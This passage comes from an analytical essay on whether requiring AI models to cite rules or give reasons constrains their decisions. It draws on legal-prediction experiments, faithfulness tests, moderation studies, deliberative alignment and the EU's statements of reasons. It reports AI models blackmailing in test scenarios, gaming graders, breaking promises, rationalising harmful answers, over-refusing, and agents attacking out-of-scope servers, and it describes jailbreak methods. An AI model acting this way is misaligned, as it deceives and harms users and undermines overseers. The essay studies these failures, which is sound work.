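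The theory predicts that having to give reasons affects judges' decisions most when clear law conflicts with their inclination. But having to give reasons changed the models' answers most in the housing survey, where no rule favored either side. This may partly reflect the choice of tasks. An experimenter could test the prediction by giving a model a strong inclination against a clear rule, for example by instructing it to favor insurance companies, and seeing whether having to give reasons makes it more likely to follow the rule.

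### Asking for reasons in legal categories

Most of these experiments accepted any reason. Engel and colleagues came closer to what a court requires by asking for a legal justification. They gave models summaries of 13 disputes about freedom of assembly and asked them to decide each as the European Court of Human Rights would. Because all the models had to justify their decisions, the experiment compares kinds of reasons and materials but doesn't test the effect of requiring reasons.

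In the simplest condition, a model had only the facts. In another, it also had an outline of the Court's method, which is to determine whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Sixteen questions led the model through these steps. In four other conditions, a program supplied material from the Court's guide to the case law, such as relevant passages or a map of how the legal concepts and precedents are related.

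Given only the facts, the models matched the Court's ruling 73 percent of the time. The outline of the method raised this by two percentage points, which could easily be chance, and did not improve the quality of the reasoning. The material from the guide raised accuracy by 7 to 23 points. The models did best when another model first combined the passages and the map into an outline for the case, without suggesting how to decide it.

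Engel and colleagues found that telling a model to argue in legal categories did very little, while giving it the content of the law helped a good deal. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that legal doctrine has a strong guiding effect on models. Some of the help may have come from new information, since the guide dates from 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and may even discuss some of the 13 cases.

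The format also limited how much the demand for legal reasons could affect the models' conclusions. Each model had to print its conclusion before its reasoning. GPT-4o therefore answered the sixteen questions only after giving its conclusion, so they could influence that conclusion only as part of the instructions. It matched the Court in 10 of the 13 cases with or without the outline. Models with hidden reasoning could work through the questions first, but they did not consistently benefit. DeepSeek-R1 improved from about 8 cases to 10, while GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting fell from 10 to 8. With so few cases, both changes may be due to chance.

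Giving the models more legal material sometimes made their answers worse. When GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting received passages from the guide, it matched the Court in 7 cases instead of 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched all 13 rulings when given only the facts, but it may have seen the decisions during training.

These findings matter for requirements to cite a rule, which are narrower than requirements to give reasons. Models working from memory scored very low on their use of precedent and could not supply the specific citations that a judgment needs. Requiring a model to cite the governing clause may therefore do little unless it also has the text of the clause. Having the text may itself improve the decision, even without a citation requirement. To measure the effect of citation, an experimenter would have to give every model the same rules and require only some of them to cite the one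 that applies. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### When reasoning first spoils a correct answer

Having a model reason before it answers changes some right answers into wrong ones. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three examples from models that answer questions about pictures. In each, the model was right when it answered before explaining, but reversed its answer when it reasoned first, even though it had recognized the relevant objects both times.

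In one example, the picture showed colorful hanging lanterns. The model that reasoned before answering acknowledged the lanterns, but then switched from judging whether they stood out to judging whether they dominated the architecture. The question did not require this stricter test, which led to the wrong answer. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate a wider trend in their results, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

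The students who rated jams may have made a similar mistake. Working through the steps helps with a long calculation, but it can harm a judgment that a model or a person can make at a glance. An AI system that screens photographs might do better to answer before it gives reasons, while one that calculates a benefit payment should probably work through the steps before it gives the amount.

### Tests on models from 2026

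Models newer than those in Katz and Zamir's study may be less rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, classifies each model's legal judgments as closest to a reference answer, a rigid application of the rule, or discretion without a legal basis.

| Model | Closest to the reference answer | Closest to rigid rule-following | Closest to ungrounded discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
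| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

These figures suggest that the best commercial models can avoid excessive rigidity, at least on these cases, so one cannot assume that requiring reasons would affect them as it affected GPT-4o. The figures do not measure the effect of requiring reasons, however, and GPT-5.6 makes so few errors here that reasons could hardly improve its score. The smaller open models have much more room for improvement, and their most common error is the one that a duty to give legal reasons should correct.

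The amount of reasoning is easier to vary in new models, but it has had little effect on how they apply rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used everyday rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in wearing brand-new ones. In an earlier experiment, people who had to wait fifteen seconds relied more on the wording than people who had to answer within four. Those who waited also had to justify their answers briefly, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

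Nunes and colleagues ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may reason before it answers. The setting had no detectable effect on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording slightly less weight at higher effort, whereas the delay had led people to give it more. The open model gpt-oss-120b found more violations at low effort than at medium or high.

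All five models' answers still depended on both the wording and the purpose of the rule, so rigid adherence to the wording is unlikely to explain the weak effect. Nunes and colleagues think the models can already apply such rules without working out the answer in steps. This explanation is plausible for a rule about shoes, but less so for a tax code.

The experiment varied only the models' private reasoning, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. Even the low setting allowed some reasoning, so the experiment had no comparison group without it. The high setting did not guarantee much more. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 returned written reasoning for only 3 of its 24 answers at high effort.

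## Whether the rule an AI model cites is the one that decided

An AI model that deletes a post and cites a platform's spam rule may have deleted it for another reason. Researchers test for this by changing one factor in a case, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions that factor.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of how to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. A model is given a story in which Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and its explanation for its judgment is that staying late seems generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the judgment changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The test covers only the factor that changed, so a model can pass it and still leave out another factor that mattered.

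Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of research. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), they showed that parts of a prompt could influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models also used hints in the prompt without mentioning them. Matton and colleagues (2025) compared how much each concept in a prompt affected the answers with how often the explanations cited it as an influence.

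A model can fail the test without hiding anything. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a question that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered from ten paragraphs of text. Removing any one paragraph changed the answer, but the model reported that only one had mattered. The researchers think it was mistaken about what its answer depended on.

### What changed the decision and what the model mentioned

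In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, a model had to decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a system, for example in a hospital. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and looking at the evidence often lost points. The model also wrote a few sentences explaining its decision. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, changed one feature of the scenario and asked again.

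| Edit | Decisions that changed | New explanations that mentioned the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cost of looking | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Make the possible problem more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Mention a named report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Raise the probability of a problem to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The explanations were accurate about cost and severity. But they often didn't mention how the prompt described the evidence, although this changed many decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also nearly always mentioned the probability, although this changed few decisions. The American judges' reasons in the war crimes appeal had the same two faults.

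Tafveez chose cases in which an edit could plausibly matter, and only 25 per model concerned the description of the evidence. Across all the scenarios, changing the description left 74 to 97 percent of decisions unchanged. A new number is also easier to mention than a change in wording, and the rewording affected how the prompt expressed probability and severity. The results therefore show that such omissions happen, but not how common they are.

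The models also gave similar explanations even when they decided differently. Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence in 96 percent of runs and o3 in 48 percent, yet both explained almost every decision by weighing expected gains against losses. This is partly because Tafveez's classification put any explanation containing such a comparison in that category. Still, someone who read only the explanations would have had trouble telling which model was more cautious.

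### Reasons for wrong answers

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open models answered multiple-choice questions with known answers, then answered again after seeing the same wrong answer asserted six times ("The answer is B"), with no indication of who had said it. They abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when the prompt only told them to double-check.

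Hu and Qu asked the models to justify their new answers and classified 3,578 justifications. When the repeated text had no stated source, 95 percent of the justifications gave reasons based on the content of the question. Only 1.4 percent acknowledged that the model had reconsidered, and 2.9 percent cited other people or a consensus that the prompt did not mention. Even when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a panel of expert professors, 76 percent gave reasons based on the content.

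Hu and Qu call this analysis exploratory. Another language model did the classifying, and the models being tested wrote their justifications after answering. But they nearly always gave a relevant reason for a wrong answer, so requiring only a reason about the content would have blocked very few of these mistakes.

### When the cited rule is only one of several

An accurate citation can still mislead the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied refusals produced by exact rules, including rules for access to computer systems, food assistance, student aid and public housing. Language models wrote only the explanations, so Arunkumar could compare each explanation with the actual grounds for the refusal.

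In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma 4 12B's explanation correctly cited the regulation on the asset limit but did not mention the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and get a second refusal because of the home.

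Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and checked whether changing the facts each explanation named could lead to approval. For refusals with several grounds, it could for 92 to 99 percent of the commercial models' explanations, but for only 23 to 70 percent of those from the smallest open models. With four or more independent grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84 percent.

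Even these figures come from a lenient test, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it named would alter the decision, even if it didn't suggest that change. When thirteen of the models wrote directly to the applicant, an applicant who followed their advice exactly would have been approved in only 8 to 56 percent of cases. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the rates don't show how often real applicants receive bad explanations.

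Part of the problem was that the models were asked for two to four sentences for an internal log. When Arunkumar also asked for every rule that had caused the refusal, the pass rate rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. An agency that uses a model to explain refusals should at least ask for all the grounds, and preferably supply them from the program that made the decision.

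The housing case also shows that the faithfulness test can mislead when two rules lead to the same result. The family would still be refused if a researcher deleted only the rule about assets or only the rule about homes, because the remaining rule would be enough. The researcher could then conclude that neither rule mattered. To find out whether a rule made the difference, researchers therefore need cases in which no other rule leads to the same result.

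### Verdicts that survive without the rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models descriptions of conduct and asked whether the conduct complied with a rule on data protection, finance, platform policy or another subject. Only 1 to 8 percent of the verdicts changed when they deleted the rule and asked again, and 2 to 12 percent changed when they substituted a rule from a different field. The four general-purpose models were right about 90 percent of the time with the correct rule, and nearly as often with no rule.

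Many of the cases were probably easy. If a company sells its customers' medical records without asking them, a model hardly needs to see the regulation, and it may have learned the regulation in training anyway. The figures are also low partly because the prompt cut off each rule after 300 characters, which sometimes removed the clause that mattered.

Sadhu and colleagues also had the models quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and one became slightly less accurate on the cases where the rule had seemed to matter least. The models already got most of those cases right, so quoting the rule could not have helped much there.

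Removing a rule has more effect when a model screens content against a list of policies. *LPG* (2026) removed only the policy a piece of content violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for this kind of screening, switched in only 36 percent.

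*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar test of another screening model, LPG-4B. The model cited the violated policy correctly 91 to 95 percent of the time, but removing that policy from the list reversed only 44.5 percent of its verdicts. In many cases, the model cited the correct policy but would have judged the content a violation without it.

### How far a rule can stretch

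Citing a rule restrains a model less if the rule can support opposite decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out because confining them longer might do more harm than good. It could have cited the first law for either decision.

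He and colleagues also adapted 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in over 85 percent of the conversations.

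The researchers then gave all five models the same instruction for interpreting a rule, such as to read it narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose. These instructions generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some worked much better than others. The instruction to read narrowly resembles the plain-meaning instruction in Katz's experiments on people.

Disagreement between models doesn't prove that any one of them could go either way, since each might stick to its own interpretation. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested more directly whether a single model could go either way. They took 15 appeals that had divided real judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model versions, some similar to those four, acted as judges.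 Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it would have won about half the time if its arguments had made no difference.

On average, the better advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive one, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the winner in 11 to 18 percent of trials with the large commercial models, and in up to 58 percent with one small model. Some of these changes were ordinary variation, since the models didn't always give the same answer even without arguments. Occasionally, a judge model named one side the winner when its reasoning seemed to support the other.

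The cases were hard by design, so their elasticity is near its highest. Still, most of the judge models clearly favored one party in more than half of the cases, whoever argued for it. In disputes like these, a model could cite respectable law for either party, so requiring a citation would probably restrain it very little. A platform's rule against publishing home addresses leaves a model much less room to justify either decision.

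### Constraint without faithfulness

Having to cite a rule can constrain a model even when its citations are unfaithful, if the system blocks every decision for which the model has no rule to cite. Suppose a moderation model tends to delete posts that criticize the platform's owner, while the platform forbids only threats, spam and publishing home addresses. If a critical post also advertises sunglasses five times, the model deletes it and cites the spam rule. The citation is unfaithful if the model would have left up the same advertisement in a post praising the owner. But a critical post that breaks no rule stays up, because the model has no rule to cite.

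The bias still affects which spam the model deletes, but no longer affects how it treats ordinary criticism. In the theory of rationalization, Dee gives up her favorite option in the same way.

A faithfulness score therefore can't show whether a citation requirement changes decisions. Faithfulness matters for other reasons. For example, the critic with the sunglasses would argue about advertising on appeal and might never discover the bias.

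The block works only if something enforces it. A simple program can reject a citation to a rule that doesn't exist, but it can't easily tell whether the "spam" rule applies to a single critical post. A second model could check that, though Arunkumar's results suggest it might approve too many citations. Three models that rated whether the reasons in refusal explanations were correct gave high ratings to 84 to 89 percent of them, and their ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a real ground from those that didn't.

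The same models did better when Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. The best of them separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly. A moderation checker might also do better with a concrete question, such as which words in the post advertise a product, than with a general one about whether the citation is correct.

Even a good checker can't do much if the list includes a catch-all rule against "content that harms the community". The model can cite it for almost any post, as a Kentucky judge could say "flight risk" about almost any defendant. The model might also describe the facts in a way that makes a narrower rule fit, so the checker should see the original post, not just the model's summary.

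### Removing a rule, with and without citation

An experimenter could measure this kind of constraint by varying whether a rule is on the model's list and whether the model must cite a rule. Suppose the experimenter collects 1,000 posts that break a platform's rule against insults and no other rule. The same model judges every post four times, with and without the insult rule on its list, and each way with and without a requirement to cite. When citation is required, a post stays up unless the model cites a listed rule that covers it. The figures in the table are invented.

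| | Insult rule on the list | Insult rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| No citation required | 900 posts deleted | 600 posts deleted |
| Citation required | 890 posts deleted | 250 posts deleted |

When the model doesn't have to cite a rule, it still deletes 600 posts that the list now permits, perhaps because its training made it treat insults as unacceptable. Requiring a citation reduces this to 250, which is 350 fewer. The requirement prevented ten deletions while the insult rule was in place, so about 340 of the 350 depended on the rule's absence. The experimenter could check which rules the model cited for the remaining 250. If it cited "threats" for most of them, either that rule covers more than its wording suggests or the check on citations is too weak.

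The requirement might make the model reluctant to delete anything. To test this, the experimenter could narrow the rule to insults against private individuals instead of removing it. If the rule decides the outcome, the model should then leave up posts insulting politicians but still delete posts insulting a neighbor. A general reluctance would reduce both kinds of deletion.

Having to write something first might also change the verdict, whatever the model wrote, much as a one-minute wait seemed to affect Liu's judges. To test this, another set of runs could require a one-sentence summary of the post instead of a citation. All the runs should use the same amount of hidden reasoning.

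If fewer posts disappear, either the citation influenced the model or the software stopped a deletion that the model would still have made. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a method that could help distinguish between the two. Researchers edit an intermediate step, such as a completed checklist, and see whether the model's final decision changes to match. Researchers could run the same test in the moderation experiment by replacing the cited rule with "no rule applies" and letting the model continue. If it still tried to delete the post, the citation had little influence, and the software was what prevented the deletion.

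Experimenters should count a model's decisions rather than rely on how good its citations look. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Law students rated the model's reasoning as more thorough when the prompt included an expert's outline of the Court's method. But with the outline, the model predicted 77 percent of the rulings correctly, compared with 82 percent without it, a difference of one case. Always guessing that the state had violated the applicant's rights would also have scored 77 percent.

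Sadhu and colleagues deleted rules and, separately, required models to quote them, but they tested how the quotation requirement affected accuracy only with the rule in place. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deletes a rule and also requires the model to quote one. A large effect in such an experiment would mean that the requirement made the model follow the list of rules more closely. That would not always be an improvement, because a platform that had forgotten to forbid insults would then have to leave them up.

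## AI systems trained or legally obliged to cite rules

A developer can train a model to recall a policy and reason from it without having it in the prompt. OpenAI announced such a method in *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) and used it on o1 and its other early reasoning models. European law similarly requires online platforms to give users a ground for every post they remove.

### Deliberative alignment

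OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety examples. It then collects risky requests and adds the relevant part of its safety policy to each one. A model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, and then an answer. Another model with access to the policy scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers. Without the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn the policy's content as well as how to apply it. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The scores come partly from a reward model that has access to the policy.

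In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to pay for a porn site and disguises the request with a simple letter code. The o1 model decodes the request, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. But its reasoning describes the request as "disallowed or borderline disallowed" before discussing the policy, so even here the decision may have come before the citation.

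OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and that it also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Doing both is impressive because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse at the other. But o1 also differed from the other models in its general training and in how long it reasoned, so the comparison shows that the combination worked, but not how much the policy citations contributed.

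The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, agreed that the method works well against jailbreaks. He objected that it only helps a model already inclined to follow the rules, by preventing mistakes, and would make a badly aligned model better at doing the wrong thing. Unlike a biased judge, a model reasoning in private can act on a bad justification without having to satisfy anyone else.

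In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to covert behavior by training models to reason from principles against it before acting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that this training carried over significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that later training on other skills weakened the effect of deliberative alignment only slightly.

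### Separating the citation from the training

A clean test would train two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, but include reasoning from the rules for only one. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test fairly close to this in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They trained two small open models on 500 harmful requests in three ways, then measured how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded. In one kind, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, and the other kind uses persuasion.

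| Training | Llama 3 8B, rewriting | Llama 3 8B, persuasion | Deepthought 8B, rewriting | Deepthought 8B, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Refuse with a stock sentence | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reason from detailed rules, then answer | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Reason from a short rule and example cases, then answer | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Reasoning from detailed rules protected the models less than training them to refuse with a stock sentence, but the stock refusals also taught them to turn away many harmless requests. Reasoning from rules may therefore help a model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. This experiment can't establish that, because the training examples differed in their answers as well as their reasoning. Some of the examples with reasoning complied with the harmful request.

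The last two rows are easier to compare because both groups of models reasoned before answering. The models that learned from cases did better against every attack and were more helpful. Jin and colleagues think that a long list of rules makes a model concentrate on the listed dangers and miss others. They compare the rules to statutes and the cases to precedents.

They also tested untrained models by putting the detailed rules in the prompt and telling the models to cite the relevant ones. This raised the success rate of the rewriting attack from 44 to 78 percent for Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 84 to 56 percent for Deepthought 8B, a reasoning model. All the models became less helpful with harmless requests, such as one about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company, perhaps because the rules drew their attention to alarming words. Telling a model to cite rules can evidently do harm if the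 model doesn't reason well enough to apply them, though these models are small and newer ones may do better.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to draft an answer, criticize it against a set of principles and revise it. The principles came in the prompt and could be new to the model. In 67 to 87 percent of comparisons, an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of models that had only been instructed to criticize and revise. So practice in applying principles seems to help models apply unfamiliar ones. But the judge assessed the answers against the same principles, and a model that has learned to write answers that one AI judge prefers may also do well with another.

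Bell and colleagues' results on refusals are more directly relevant to citation. Faced with adversarial requests, the trained models refused about as often as before, but they cited a principle in their refusals significantly more often. The training may still have changed which requests the models refused, and the study did find fewer serious violations of the principles overall.

### A constitution that gives reasons

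By contrast, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that rules make a model's behavior predictable and easy to evaluate but can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", whereas judgment can adapt to new situations.

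The drawback of relying on judgment is that the accepted reasons are easier to stretch. A model that may weigh a user's freedom against the risk of harm can often find a respectable case for either answer, while a flat ban on helping to make biological weapons leaves much less room for argument. Anthropic's mixture of judgment and flat bans therefore makes sense if applying a ban too rigidly usually does little harm but a clever excuse for breaking it would occasionally be disastrous.

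*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which studied earlier constitutions, found that a list of principles doesn't settle what to do when principles conflict or none quite fits. An AI judge that applies the list can fill these gaps with its own preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model received a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved surprisingly well, but more specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviors.

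### Which training carries over to new situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether explaining good behavior to a model works better than just demonstrating it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional scenarios in which it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, and it used such means 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

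The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of reasons than one between different models. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning for these examples, so the explanations were part of the visible answer. These explanations may also have improved the answers in other ways.

The most useful examples, in which an assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, were quite unlike the test. They produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. But the improvement depended on the quality of the advice, not just on giving reasons. Claude normally rewrote each answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent with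 it.

Kutasov and colleagues did not train a third model to cite rules without reasons. Khursheed and colleagues compared rules with and without reasons more directly, using the open model gpt-oss-20b and three constitutions with the same five rules. One rule was to avoid harm, and another was to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned its constitution. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, and the second stated that they were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favor America. Under that constitution, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

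The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, and the three constitutions held up about equally badly. This counts against the idea that any reason makes a rule stronger. But national advantage is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and a better one might have worked. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. They report that in an earlier study by Li and colleagues (2026), models that learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. Li and colleagues did not reward violations, which may explain the difference.

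Learning the text of a rule can make a model follow it more often, even without practice. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this by training models on documents about a seven-clause charter, then giving them practice in following five of the clauses. In one model, compliance with the other two clauses was 19 percent with practice alone and 53 percent with the documents as well. In another, it rose from 26 to 37 percent. All the models followed the five practiced clauses, with or without the documents. A model that has learned a rule but never practiced it will therefore probably follow it only some of the time.

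Good behavior can also carry over to new tasks when a model has no rules to cite. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, which made up 5 percent of the final stage of training. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by 9 percentage points on average. In another version, the conversations were only about health, yet the model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. Nobody has compared this method with training on cited rules, so it isn't clear which one's effects carry over better.

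### Rewarding the citation

If a developer rewards a model for citing rules, the model may learn to produce citations that the grader accepts. Suppose a model that decides benefit claims earns one point for a correct decision and another for citing a clause that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts "insufficient evidence" for almost any refusal, the model can raise its score by citing that clause whenever it refuses a claim, without reading claims more carefully or changing its decisions.

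Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to what a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task.

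Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent if they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across a set of coding tasks, the later versions also sided more often with the grader against users and developers, but how often they sided with users over developers changed little. This makes it less likely that they had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

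This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to follow its grader, at least in a run without safety training. The researchers didn't reward or measure citations, but the finding could also apply to a grader that scores them. The stated reasons can also mislead in the other direction. In one case, a model sided with the users and explained that graders would reward it for doing so.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by scoring only the answer, not the reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues did so, but their models still learned to make excuses. The researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Halfway through training, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. By the end there was almost no difference.

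The models did differ in their reasoning. Those with a constitution argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model argued this way for only 34 percent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Even the initial delay did not depend on the rule against harm, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule was delayed about as much.

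These models nearly always produced a rationale, and nobody was there to reject it. They mostly responded to the rules by producing excuses for not following them. The excuses had one practical benefit, because a person or program monitoring the reasoning could notice them and stop the training.

Models have also broken rules they knew outside such experiments. Khursheed and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The first case suggests that recalling a rule may not stop a model from breaking it, and the second suggests that a model can get around a rule by misdescribing the facts.

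### Statements of reasons in the European Union

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a user's content to send the user a statement of reasons, whether or not a model made the decision. The statement must identify the law or platform rule that the content broke and explain why it applies. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated systems, as *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023, and they send a copy of each statement, without the content itself, to a public database.

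*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353 million statements from eight social media platforms in the first 100 days. These statements were less than a quarter of all those in the database, which implies a total of almost 1.5 billion, or about 15 million a day. No platform could have people write reasons at that rate, so software has to fill in the forms, and each additional statement takes practically no effort.

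Platforms give little detail about why they moderate content, according to the research reviewed in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). More than 99.8 percent of their statements of reasons cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The free-text explanations are often formulaic, platforms seldom fill in the optional fields, and nearly half of the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory label. TikTok moderated almost 350 times as much content per user as X, but its reasons were no more or less detailed.

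A platform can legitimately cite its terms when it removes content, since much of what platforms remove is legal. But a statement can cite the terms without identifying the rule. One of the database's seventeen categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that its subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and forbidden goods, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the vague label. Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the terms of 31 services into the categories, but its classifications often differed from a human reader's, so the overlap in the official list is the better evidence.

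Users may receive better explanations than the public sees, because the database has to leave out personal data. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 published statements, notes this limit. But the law requires only that a statement be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and gives no benchmark for this.

None of these studies finds that the duty changed which posts platforms remove, and the database is badly suited to showing such a change because it contains only restrictions. If a moderator or a model abandoned a removal because no rule covered the post, the platform would have nothing to report, just as clinicians who canceled a prescription left no justification behind. There is also no good record from before the law, because, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains, outsiders could learn little about individual decisions until the database opened. A platform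 could measure the effect from its own records by comparing how often it removed similar posts inside and outside the EU, before and after August 2023.

### The price of a bad reason

The table compares what can happen to an appeal judge, an AI model and a platform in the EU if they give a bad reason.

| Sanction | Appeal judge | AI model | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A higher court can overturn the ruling | A grader can give a low score in training, and a person or program can block a decision later | The user can challenge the removal |
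| Precedent | Lawyers can quote the reason in later cases | Usually none, since a new conversation starts without the earlier reasons | Little, since outsiders can't see the posts and compare them |
| Reputation | Lawyers and other judges read the signed opinion | The developer's reputation may suffer | Researchers and journalists can criticize vague statements |
| Penalty | Rarely any | Retraining | A fine from the European Commission |

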